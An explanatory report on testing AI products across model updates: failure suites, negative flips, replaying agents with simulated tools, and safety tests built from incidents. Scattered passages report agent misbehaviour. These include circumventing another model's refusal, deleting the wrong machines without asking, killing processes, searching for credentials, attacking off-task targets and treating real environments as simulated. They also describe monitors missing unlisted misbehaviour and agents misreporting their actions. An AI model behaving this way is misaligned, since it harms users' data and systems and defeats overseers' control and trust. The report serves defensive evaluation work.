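OpenAI could weigh shorter, less flattering replies against more factual errors before it updated GPT-6 Luna. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually learns of such trade-offs after the update. It buys access through an API, and its software adds a system prompt and any documents it has looked up for the user's question, a step called retrieval. The provider can change or withdraw the model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business software, providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release.

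Providers may offer a model under both a general name and the names of dated snapshots. OpenAI did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, and by November 2023 it had twice moved the general name to a newer snapshot. Developers who used that name got a different model without changing any code. Developers who use a dated snapshot can avoid such a change until the provider retires that snapshot. Even then, faults in the provider's servers can alter the replies, as Claude users found in August 2025.

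Such changes are hard to detect from a few runs. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure may have been chance.

The team also changes its own prompts and retrieval system, so it has to test each change separately. Suppose a company runs an advice assistant for small businesses. The old model with the old prompt passes 86% of the company's failure suite, the new model with the old prompt passes 79%, and the new model with a rewritten prompt passes 89%. Changing the model lowered the pass rate by seven points, and rewriting the prompt raised it by ten. All three runs have to use the same stored documents, and a further run with live retrieval then tests the search.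 Many products also send each question through several prompts, for example to check its safety, reword it and format the answer, and each prompt needs its own test cases.

Small companies also have few conversations to learn from. If this one has 500 a day, a failure that affects one conversation in 5,000 will appear about three times a month. OpenAI's deployment simulation used hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a company this small cannot copy it for rare failures. It will probably have to write some test cases by hand.

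### One task on five versions of GPT-3.5

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* described the developer's problem in 2023. The researchers asked five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts were 1,000 internet comments, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, of which 74 were toxic. The researchers used four prompts. One put a short instruction before the text, and another put it after. The third added a detailed description of toxicity, and the fourth added two labelled examples.

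The researchers treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than five points. Many of these updates skip versions. Between consecutive releases, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 cases, so a newer model was about as likely to do worse on this task as better.

The effect also depended on the prompt. These are the accuracies on the internet comments for the four later models:

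| Prompt | Nov 2022 | Mar 2023 | June 2023 | Sept 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction first | 86.2% | 76.7% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Short instruction last | 81.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 51.8% |
| Detailed description | 93.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Short instruction and examples | 93.3% | 73.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% |

The March and June models are the two snapshots behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo. Moving from the March model to the June one lowered the simplest prompt's score by 9.6 points and raised the score of the prompt with examples by about four. In September, the detailed prompt went from the best of the four to 8.7 points behind the one with examples. A team should therefore keep its discarded prompts and try them again on each new model.

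These accuracies are worse than they look, because a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any result in the table. The score of 51.8% means 482 errors. Only 41 comments were toxic, so at least 441 of those errors were non-toxic comments that the model labelled toxic.

On GitHub, by contrast, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions. Individual labels went from right to wrong in 10.9% of cases, so the researchers considered it impractical to treat every case as its own test. They recommended testing groups of similar cases, such as toxic comments about code, and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount.

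### When a better model breaks working cases

A negative flip is a case that used to work but that an update breaks. Published negative flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, divides the number of negative flips by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old model got right. In the earlier example of 200 conversations, the old model passed 120 and 15 of those got worse, so the rate is 7.5% by the first definition and 12.5% by the second.

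*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates of open models, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better overall. Most such figures come from a single reply per case, so they include chance flips. In 63.8% of the regressions in the 2023 study, however, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs, so chance was not the whole explanation.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, separated lasting changes from chance on much newer models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions from three public tests, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels, the same procedure found no changes.

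| Update | Test | Average score, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

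This confirms the main finding of the 2023 study for models three years newer, since performance on some questions fell even where the average rose. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models still sometimes fail, so the rates would be lower on easy tasks. But a failure suite also consists of difficult cases, so a team could reasonably expect similar rates there.

Xu and Wu's results also qualify the advice to test only groups of cases. A team can use individual cases as tests if it runs each one often enough, but one run is far too few. Xu and Wu drew one reply per question from each model and compared these replies with their full data. Of the 202 reliable regressions, 87 appeared as a change from right to wrong, 105 showed no change, and 10 looked like improvements. About half of the apparent regressions in the single runs were not reliable.

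*Beyond the Mean* (2026), which measured similar changes in small Llama and Qwen models, suggests at least three runs as an alternative that takes little compute. Three runs give a better estimate of the average but can't establish that a single case has changed. Even if a case passes all three runs on the old version and fails all three on the new one, Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of passes and failures, gives a p-value of 10%.

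Part of the regression on following instructions came from formatting. The test has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that ignores certain surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict rule but only 0.04 points below on the loose one. The difference matters if another program has to read the replies, but the team may be able to remove the extra formatting in its own code and keep the new model.

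Developers would like to know in advance which requests will flip so they can send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the new model's word probabilities. The best one varied with the task and the update. Some were useful enough to demonstrate this routing, but they require access to a model's internal values, which closed models do not expose. Developers would also lose this option once the provider retired the old model.

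### Tools for comparing two models

A team with hundreds of changed replies needs to find out what the changes have in common. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool from Adobe that groups the differences. The user states a goal, and GPT-4 reads both models' replies and describes how they differ, for example that the new summaries leave out dates. GPT-3.5 then checks every reply against the description and highlights the ones that match. If the user approves a description, the tool turns it into an automatic check for later runs.

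Dixit and colleagues tested these steps on artificial texts with known differences. About 69% of the replies the tool highlighted had the fault, but it found only 38% of the replies that had it. If 100 replies had the fault, the tool would highlight about 55 replies, and about 38 of those would have it. The highlighted replies are useful as examples, but counting them would badly underestimate how common a fault is.

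Dixit and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people experienced in writing prompts. In 15 minutes per set of replies, participants found 165 errors with RETAIN and 86 with a spreadsheet. The researchers had planted these errors, so real regressions may be harder to spot. Participants then had 15 minutes to adapt a GPT-3.5 prompt to the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Those using RETAIN averaged 4.55 edits, against 2.6 for those using an ordinary programming notebook, and their final prompts scored higher on similarity to reference texts (0.704 against 0.625). Different people used each tool for this task, and with only 12 participants, differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

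Developers of programming assistants can test a model by running the code it writes. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on Python programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task. It ran unit tests on the programs, searched them for known kinds of fault, and measured their speed and memory use. The 1,304 tasks came from two public test sets rather than from past failures, but a team can add its own tasks if it supplies unit tests.

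When Abbassi and colleagues moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, incorrect programs became 4.2 points less common on short algorithm exercises but 12.2 points more common on tasks that use many software libraries. On the library tasks, programs that used something they had not imported or declared became 51.6 points more common. Incorrect programs rose far less, which suggests that many of these omissions broke nothing that had worked before. Moving from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini made the generated programs significantly slower on 80.5% of the algorithm exercises, though this figure does not show how much slower they were.

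Abbassi and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge programs by reading them. Its judgments showed a fine-tuned model getting 3.0 points worse, while the unit tests showed it getting 2.0 points better. The judge caught only 40% of the incorrect programs, and it rejected a correct one on the mistaken grounds that "grunt" does not contain the letters "run". Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but running the code is still better when it can settle the question.

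### Deciding whether to switch

Some failures, such as revealing another customer's data, should block a switch to a new model however good its average results are. Chishti and colleagues propose that teams write these requirements down before testing. In their example of a programming assistant, every reply in JSON (a text format that other programs read) must be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. More than 95% of the database programs must pass their tests, including some mandatory ones. Chishti and colleagues call their thresholds intuitive, and their trial was a manual check with 25 prompts on several Claude models.

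A requirement of zero failures becomes stricter as the team runs more tests. Suppose the advice company marks 40 of its 300 cases as blocking and runs each ten times. A model that fails 1% of the time on these cases has a 98% chance of failing at least once in the 400 replies, and even one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 33% chance. The team should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and have a person check every reported failure. It should also not keep rerunning the test until the model passes. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 30% chance of passing one test, but a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.

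The company can average the results of the other 260 cases. The houseplant conversation belongs in this group, because mild over-praise is a matter of degree and no single reply should decide the result. Suppose the old model passes 86% of these cases and the new one, with its rewritten prompt, passes 89%. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked example, ten replies per case give a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.6 to +7.6 points. If the company had decided to accept a loss of up to three points, the new model passes. A rule that blocks the new model only if the drop is statistically significant would be worse, because a team could satisfy it more easily by running fewer tests.

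Some cases can get worse even when the average does not, so the team also looks for these negative flips. If a case passed all ten runs with the old model and no more than five with the new one, the p-value is at most about 3%. At the rates Xu and Wu found where the average had risen, 13 to 25 of 300 cases would be reliably worse, though ten runs per case would not detect all of them. The team should rerun the cases it finds and read the replies, since several may share a cause that one change to the prompt would fix.

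If the provider is about to retire the old model, refusing the new one only delays the switch. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, moves its product to a new model. Its developers run a set of migration tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run regression tests on the product's current workload and add new failures to the migration tests. The first migration took a couple of months, and later ones a couple of weeks. Ueno and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect changing models to take as much prompt work as a new product does.

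### What ten runs of 300 cases cost

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Suppose the advice company's prefixes average 3,000 tokens and the replies average 500, and every model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. For each reply, the grader reads 4,000 tokens, including the rubric, and writes 200.

| Step | Replies | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
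|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3,000 | 9 million | 1.5 million | $49.50 |
| New model | 3,000 | 9 million | 1.5 million | $49.50 |
| Grader | 6,000 | 24 million | 1.2 million | $90.00 |
| Total | | | | $189.00 |

If someone then reads 200 of the replies at three minutes each, the reading takes ten hours, or $600 at $60 an hour. The company is therefore more likely to run short of people's time than of money for model runs. Model runs cost more when the model reasons at length. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 3,766 tokens per answer on Xu and Wu's mathematics questions. At that length, the new model's 3,000 replies would cost about $196 instead of $49.50.

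The company can save money by grading only one reply per case while it is still rewriting the prompt. Testing twenty prompts this way would cost another $189 in total. On a suite of this size, the company could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, compared with six for ten replies per case. That is enough to discard bad prompts. The company can then use ten replies per case for the final choice, preferably with some cases it has not used for tuning.

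### A proposal for regulated software

Zhou's framework from January 2026 is a more complete plan for software in fields such as healthcare. It sorts risks into factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Its fixed regression suite combines important cases from these categories with earlier failures. Testers check whether a new version breaks a requirement that the old one met, such as refusing to give a diagnosis.

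The amount of testing depends on the change. Switching model providers might require the whole suite and a new round of deliberate attacks, while a small prompt edit might need only the relevant cases. Zhou also wants organisations to name who designs, runs and reviews the tests, and to decide beforehand which results block a release. But the framework sets no thresholds, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

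Zhou's framework draws on experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform. Zhou gives examples of how the assistant could fail, such as by mixing old and current procedures, and acknowledges that the framework has not been evaluated across several organisations or uses. It is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet that companies using it have fewer incidents.

### Trying the new model on real users

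For high-risk uses, Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new model answers real requests but nobody acts on its answers. This tests requests that nobody thought to put in the test suite, and it uses live retrieval. The company pays for two replies to each request and still doesn't learn how users react to the new model's replies. If the assistant can send emails or edit files, the shadow copy needs simulated tools so that it doesn't repeat the live model's actions.

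In a staged rollout, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. It can see whether users rephrase their questions more often, replies arrive too slowly, or the model gives in to users over a long conversation. Zhou recommends deciding in advance what would stop the rollout. The company also has to grade a sample of the conversations, because users may like a flattering model, as they did in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

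With little traffic, a staged rollout finds only common faults quickly. If the advice company gives the new model to 10% of its users, it collects about 50 conversations a day. A fault that occurs in 5% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing within 59 conversations, or a little over a day. For a fault that occurs in one conversation in 500, reaching the same chance takes about 1,500 conversations, or 30 days, and someone still has to notice it. The company should therefore start the rollout well over a month before the provider retires the old model, while it can still switch back.

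## Replaying agents whose tools and files have changed

The advice company's assistant mostly answers questions, so a stored prefix contains nearly everything a new model needs to reply. An agent that edits files or sends emails is harder to replay, because each step depends on what its tools returned at the time. The files may have changed, and a service that was down may be working again. A new model may also call a tool that the old one never called, and the stored conversation contains no result for that call.

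These problems get worse as tasks get longer. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results, can include hundreds of calls. If each call by the new model has a 95% chance of matching one the old model made, the chance that every call matches is 36% over 20 calls and 0.6% over 100.

In an invented example, a photographer asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting finished projects. The agent searches for folders that nobody has opened in 90 days, finds three, and deletes them without looking inside. One of them, Harlow, held the only copies of the photos for a book she is still working on.

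The team cuts the trajectory just before the deletion, so the prefix ends with the search results instead of a user message. Cutting at the photographer's request instead would also test how the new model searches, but the team would then need results for more tool calls. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra uses a late cut, starting right after a second model has refused the agent's command. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

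A failure much like the photographer's happened inside OpenAI in 2026. According to OpenAI, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only in software). The model could not find them where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on three other machines without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them may have been lost. A replay of this case would have to reproduce the failed lookup, because the model might have behaved well if it had found the right machines.

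### Four ways to answer a tool call

When the new model calls a tool during the replay, something has to answer. In the photographer's case, there are four options:

| Source of the answer | The new model opens the Harlow folder | The new model deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | No recording exists | It gets the old confirmation |
| Restored snapshot | It sees the photographs | A copy disappears |
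| Simulated tool | It sees contents that another model invented | It gets an invented confirmation |
| Live drive | It sees whatever is there today | Real files disappear |

Recorded results are cheap, safe and the same every time. They can show that the new model repeats the deletion, but if it sensibly looks inside the folder first, there is no recorded result to return, because the old agent never did that. *Build a regression suite from production*, a guide from the software vendor ZenML, describes software that looks for a matching call in all the recordings in the test set and, if it finds none, can stop the replay instead of contacting the live tool. With one type of agent, however, calls go to the real tool by default and the developer has to switch each tool to recordings by name, so a developer who forgot to list the deletion tool could lose files during a test.

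Stopped replays also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose a team replays 200 failures, 120 of the replays finish, and the new model repeats the error in six of those. The failure rate among finished replays is 5%, but the other 80 stopped because the new model did something different, which could have been better or worse. The failure rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

A restored snapshot of the drive lets the new model open the folder and find the photographs. The team can then check which files are left at the end, whatever commands the model used. But somebody must have saved the drive's contents before the deletion, and the snapshot does not include anything outside the drive, such as a colleague who could say whether the Harlow folder is still in use. The team also has to set back the test machine's clock. Otherwise, if the test runs six months later, a new search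 for folders that nobody has opened in 90 days may return every folder on the drive.

An agent can also protect every file by doing nothing, so the test has to check whether it finished the task. OpenAI reports two scores for a test in which agents work among files and changes they should not overwrite. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on protecting the data alone. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

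A language model that simulates the drive can answer any call, including ones nobody expected, but it has to invent the contents of the Harlow folder. If it invents a set of old exports, deleting the folder is the right decision, and the test no longer checks for the original mistake. If it adds a file named "do not delete", the test becomes too easy. Its answers may also contradict earlier steps, for example by listing a folder that the agent has already deleted.

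Running the agent on the live drive tests the real permissions and services, which no copy reproduces exactly. But the Harlow folder may be gone, and if the photographer has recovered her pictures from a backup, the new model could delete them again. As Williams and colleagues point out, a test on live systems can cause the harm it is meant to predict. Live testing is much safer when the agent has read-only access.

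### Mock replay

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure propose a replay method based on recorded results. They describe an agent that investigates faults in computer systems without supervision. At each step, the agent records why it acted, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan.

They propose three ways to use these records. In "narrate" mode, a person reads through the old investigation and nothing runs. In "live" mode, the agent reruns the original plan on today's systems, which can show whether a repair worked. In "mock" mode, a new model or prompt receives the recorded tool results, and a report compares its conclusions with the old ones at each step and at the end.

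In their example, an agent investigated failed connections to a database. It first confirmed that the database's network address was working, then found that one of three machines had stopped accepting connections. It changed its plan and traced the fault to a lack of memory on that machine. A mock replay would show whether a newer model reached the same diagnosis from the same evidence.

Recorded results suit this agent better than the photographer's because its investigation only reads information. Checking one machine doesn't change what the agent would find on another, so the recordings remain valid if the new model makes the same checks in a different order. They don't help if the new model checks something the old one didn't.

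Vispute and Kadam want to measure how often the old and new models reach the same verdict, which is a reasonable way to look for unexpected changes. In a failure suite, though, the old verdict was wrong, so a new model that agrees with it has also failed. The team needs to record the correct diagnosis separately.

Mock replay is still a proposal. Vispute and Kadam describe a reference implementation and an early deployment of the agent, but they have planned, not run, the main test, which would replay 50 incidents with a different prompt. They estimate that a ten-step investigation would need 25 to 130 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 560 kilobytes for a system that saves the agent's full state at every step. The estimate comes from a stylised example, and they call it preliminary motivation, not a validated result.

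An agent may report that it searched one region when its tool call named another. Vispute and Kadam therefore propose logging tool calls, commands and file changes independently, where the agent cannot alter the logs, and comparing those logs with the agent's own account. A team that built a replay from the agent's account alone could be testing something that never happened.

### OpenAI's simulated tools

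Williams and colleagues combined all four sources of answers in an experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The chat version of deployment simulation had made its largest error on calculator hacking, a misuse of a tool, so they wanted to know whether they could make replayed tools more realistic. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees, sampled at random from traffic for which they had the complete state of the code.

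GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each conversation. That turn could include many tool calls. A separate copy of GPT-5.4, with up to four aids, simulated the tools, so GPT-5.5 did not act on live systems.

First, the simulator had access to the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the old model, the simulator could return the same result, and if the call was similar, it could adapt the old result. The trajectory also helped it reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues consider these faults important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original trajectory is less useful once the new model acts very differently from the old one.

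The simulator could also use a copy of the code as it was at the time, including files the employee had not yet added to the project's version history. The copy was in a container, an isolated environment where programs can run without affecting other systems. If a command needed nothing from outside the container, the simulator could run it there and return the actual output. In the photographer's case, this would be like giving the simulator a copy of the drive, so it would not have to invent the contents of the Harlow folder.

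When the simulator could not run a tool, it could search a database of past calls and responses from other conversations to see what that tool's output normally looks like. Finally, it had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything. However, these lookups return current answers, which may differ from those on the day of the original conversation.

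Williams and colleagues measured realism with a discriminator, another copy of GPT-5.4. It saw the start of a conversation and two versions of the last turn, the original and the simulated one, in random order. It had to pick the original, so it would choose a perfect simulation about half the time. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid they tested appeared to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

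This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator. A model may rate its own simulated output as plausible, and a different judge might notice things that it misses. The team also spent eight rounds alternately improving the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator, so the simulator could adapt to this particular discriminator.

In its later system cards, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. OpenAI reports that Sol wrongly chose the simulated version 42% of the time when the candidate was Sol itself and 42.6% of the time when it was GPT-6 Astra, so the judge was right in about 58% of cases. The simulations were still hard to spot, but less so than the earlier 49.5% suggests. The stronger judge may explain the difference, although the candidate models and the tasks had changed too.

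### Why a realistic replay can give the wrong rate

An average of 49.5% can hide a group of cases that the simulator handles badly. Suppose a service fails in 10% of the original conversations, and the discriminator always recognises the simulation in those. If it mistakes the simulation for the real conversation 55% of the time in the rest, the overall figure is still 49.5%. Agents may be most likely to misbehave in the conversations where a service fails.

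A simulation can also look realistic in every case and still remove the opportunity to misbehave. A Harlow folder full of old exports is as believable as one that holds the only copies of a book's photographs, but deleting the old exports is harmless. Misbehaviour can also be very rare. When OpenAI replayed coding work with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 0.01% of the trajectories for both models contained severe misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, 50,000 replays would contain about five cases, and a simulator that prevented all five could still receive an excellent average realism score.

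As with chats, a more direct check is to replay a model on its own past work. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and found that the simulated and real rates were "just about" within error bars of each other. That is encouraging, but the error bars are wide for rare behaviour, so a sizeable error is still possible. The check also doesn't show that the simulator will work when a new model makes tool calls that GPT-5.4 would not have made.

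The best published evidence that the method works for agents is that OpenAI correctly predicted that severe misbehaviour would rise with GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI does not give the rates it measured in actual use. Some of the replayed conversations came from a pre-release version of Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting Sol's behaviour from GPT-5.5's conversations alone.

In OpenAI's September replay of 54,218 coding tasks, severe flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. But OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI included only tasks whose conversation and files it could recover. Work that depends on outside systems is harder to reconstruct, so if agents misbehave more often in such work, the replay will underestimate the problem for both models.

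The monitor can also underrate kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. In April, OpenAI tested this by removing the descriptions of known kinds from the instructions, one at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them level 3, the level for severe misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could overlook a new kind of failure even if the simulation reproduced it perfectly.

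### Tests built from agent incidents

After its long-running model took unwanted actions in 2026, OpenAI developed adversarial tests from the failures. It also replayed the original environments with the same model to test new safeguards. It does not describe giving the original trajectories to a successor model, which is how a team would use a failure suite of chats.

A replay of this kind needs careful counting because the model may not attempt the same action again. Suppose a team runs 100 replays with a new safeguard, and the model attempts a harmful action in four of them and succeeds in two. The safeguard stopped half of the attempts, but it would seem to work 98% of the time if the team counted every replay that ended without harm as a success.

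One of the actions that OpenAI's safeguards missed shows how the environment can affect both what a model does and how much harm results. The model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. That command also timed out, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. The model might never have tried this in a replay where commands worked normally, but it could have interrupted a lot of other work in one where only the last command worked. The grader should therefore label both what the agent attempted and what changed.

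OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in also uses a new situation that resembles the incident instead of recreating it. GPT-6 Astra passed the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol often failed it. OpenAI says it did not design any training tasks to imitate the test, although Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also cautions that the test has only two off-limits targets, so the result is limited evidence about other tasks. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but this claim is about the safeguards, not how a newer model would behave.

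With a new situation instead of an exact replay, the team can vary the details to produce many cases from one incident, and it doesn't have to rebuild another company's systems. But the new cases may leave out whatever caused the original failure. The team can check for this by running the new test on the model that originally failed, as with the GPT-4o sycophancy test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also built a test from real incidents in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Other language models simulated all the tools, so the test could not harm anyone. Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in a minority of runs, and hardly ever when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use.

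Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, the results are much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But a model may also mistake a real target for a fake one and attack it. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their task.
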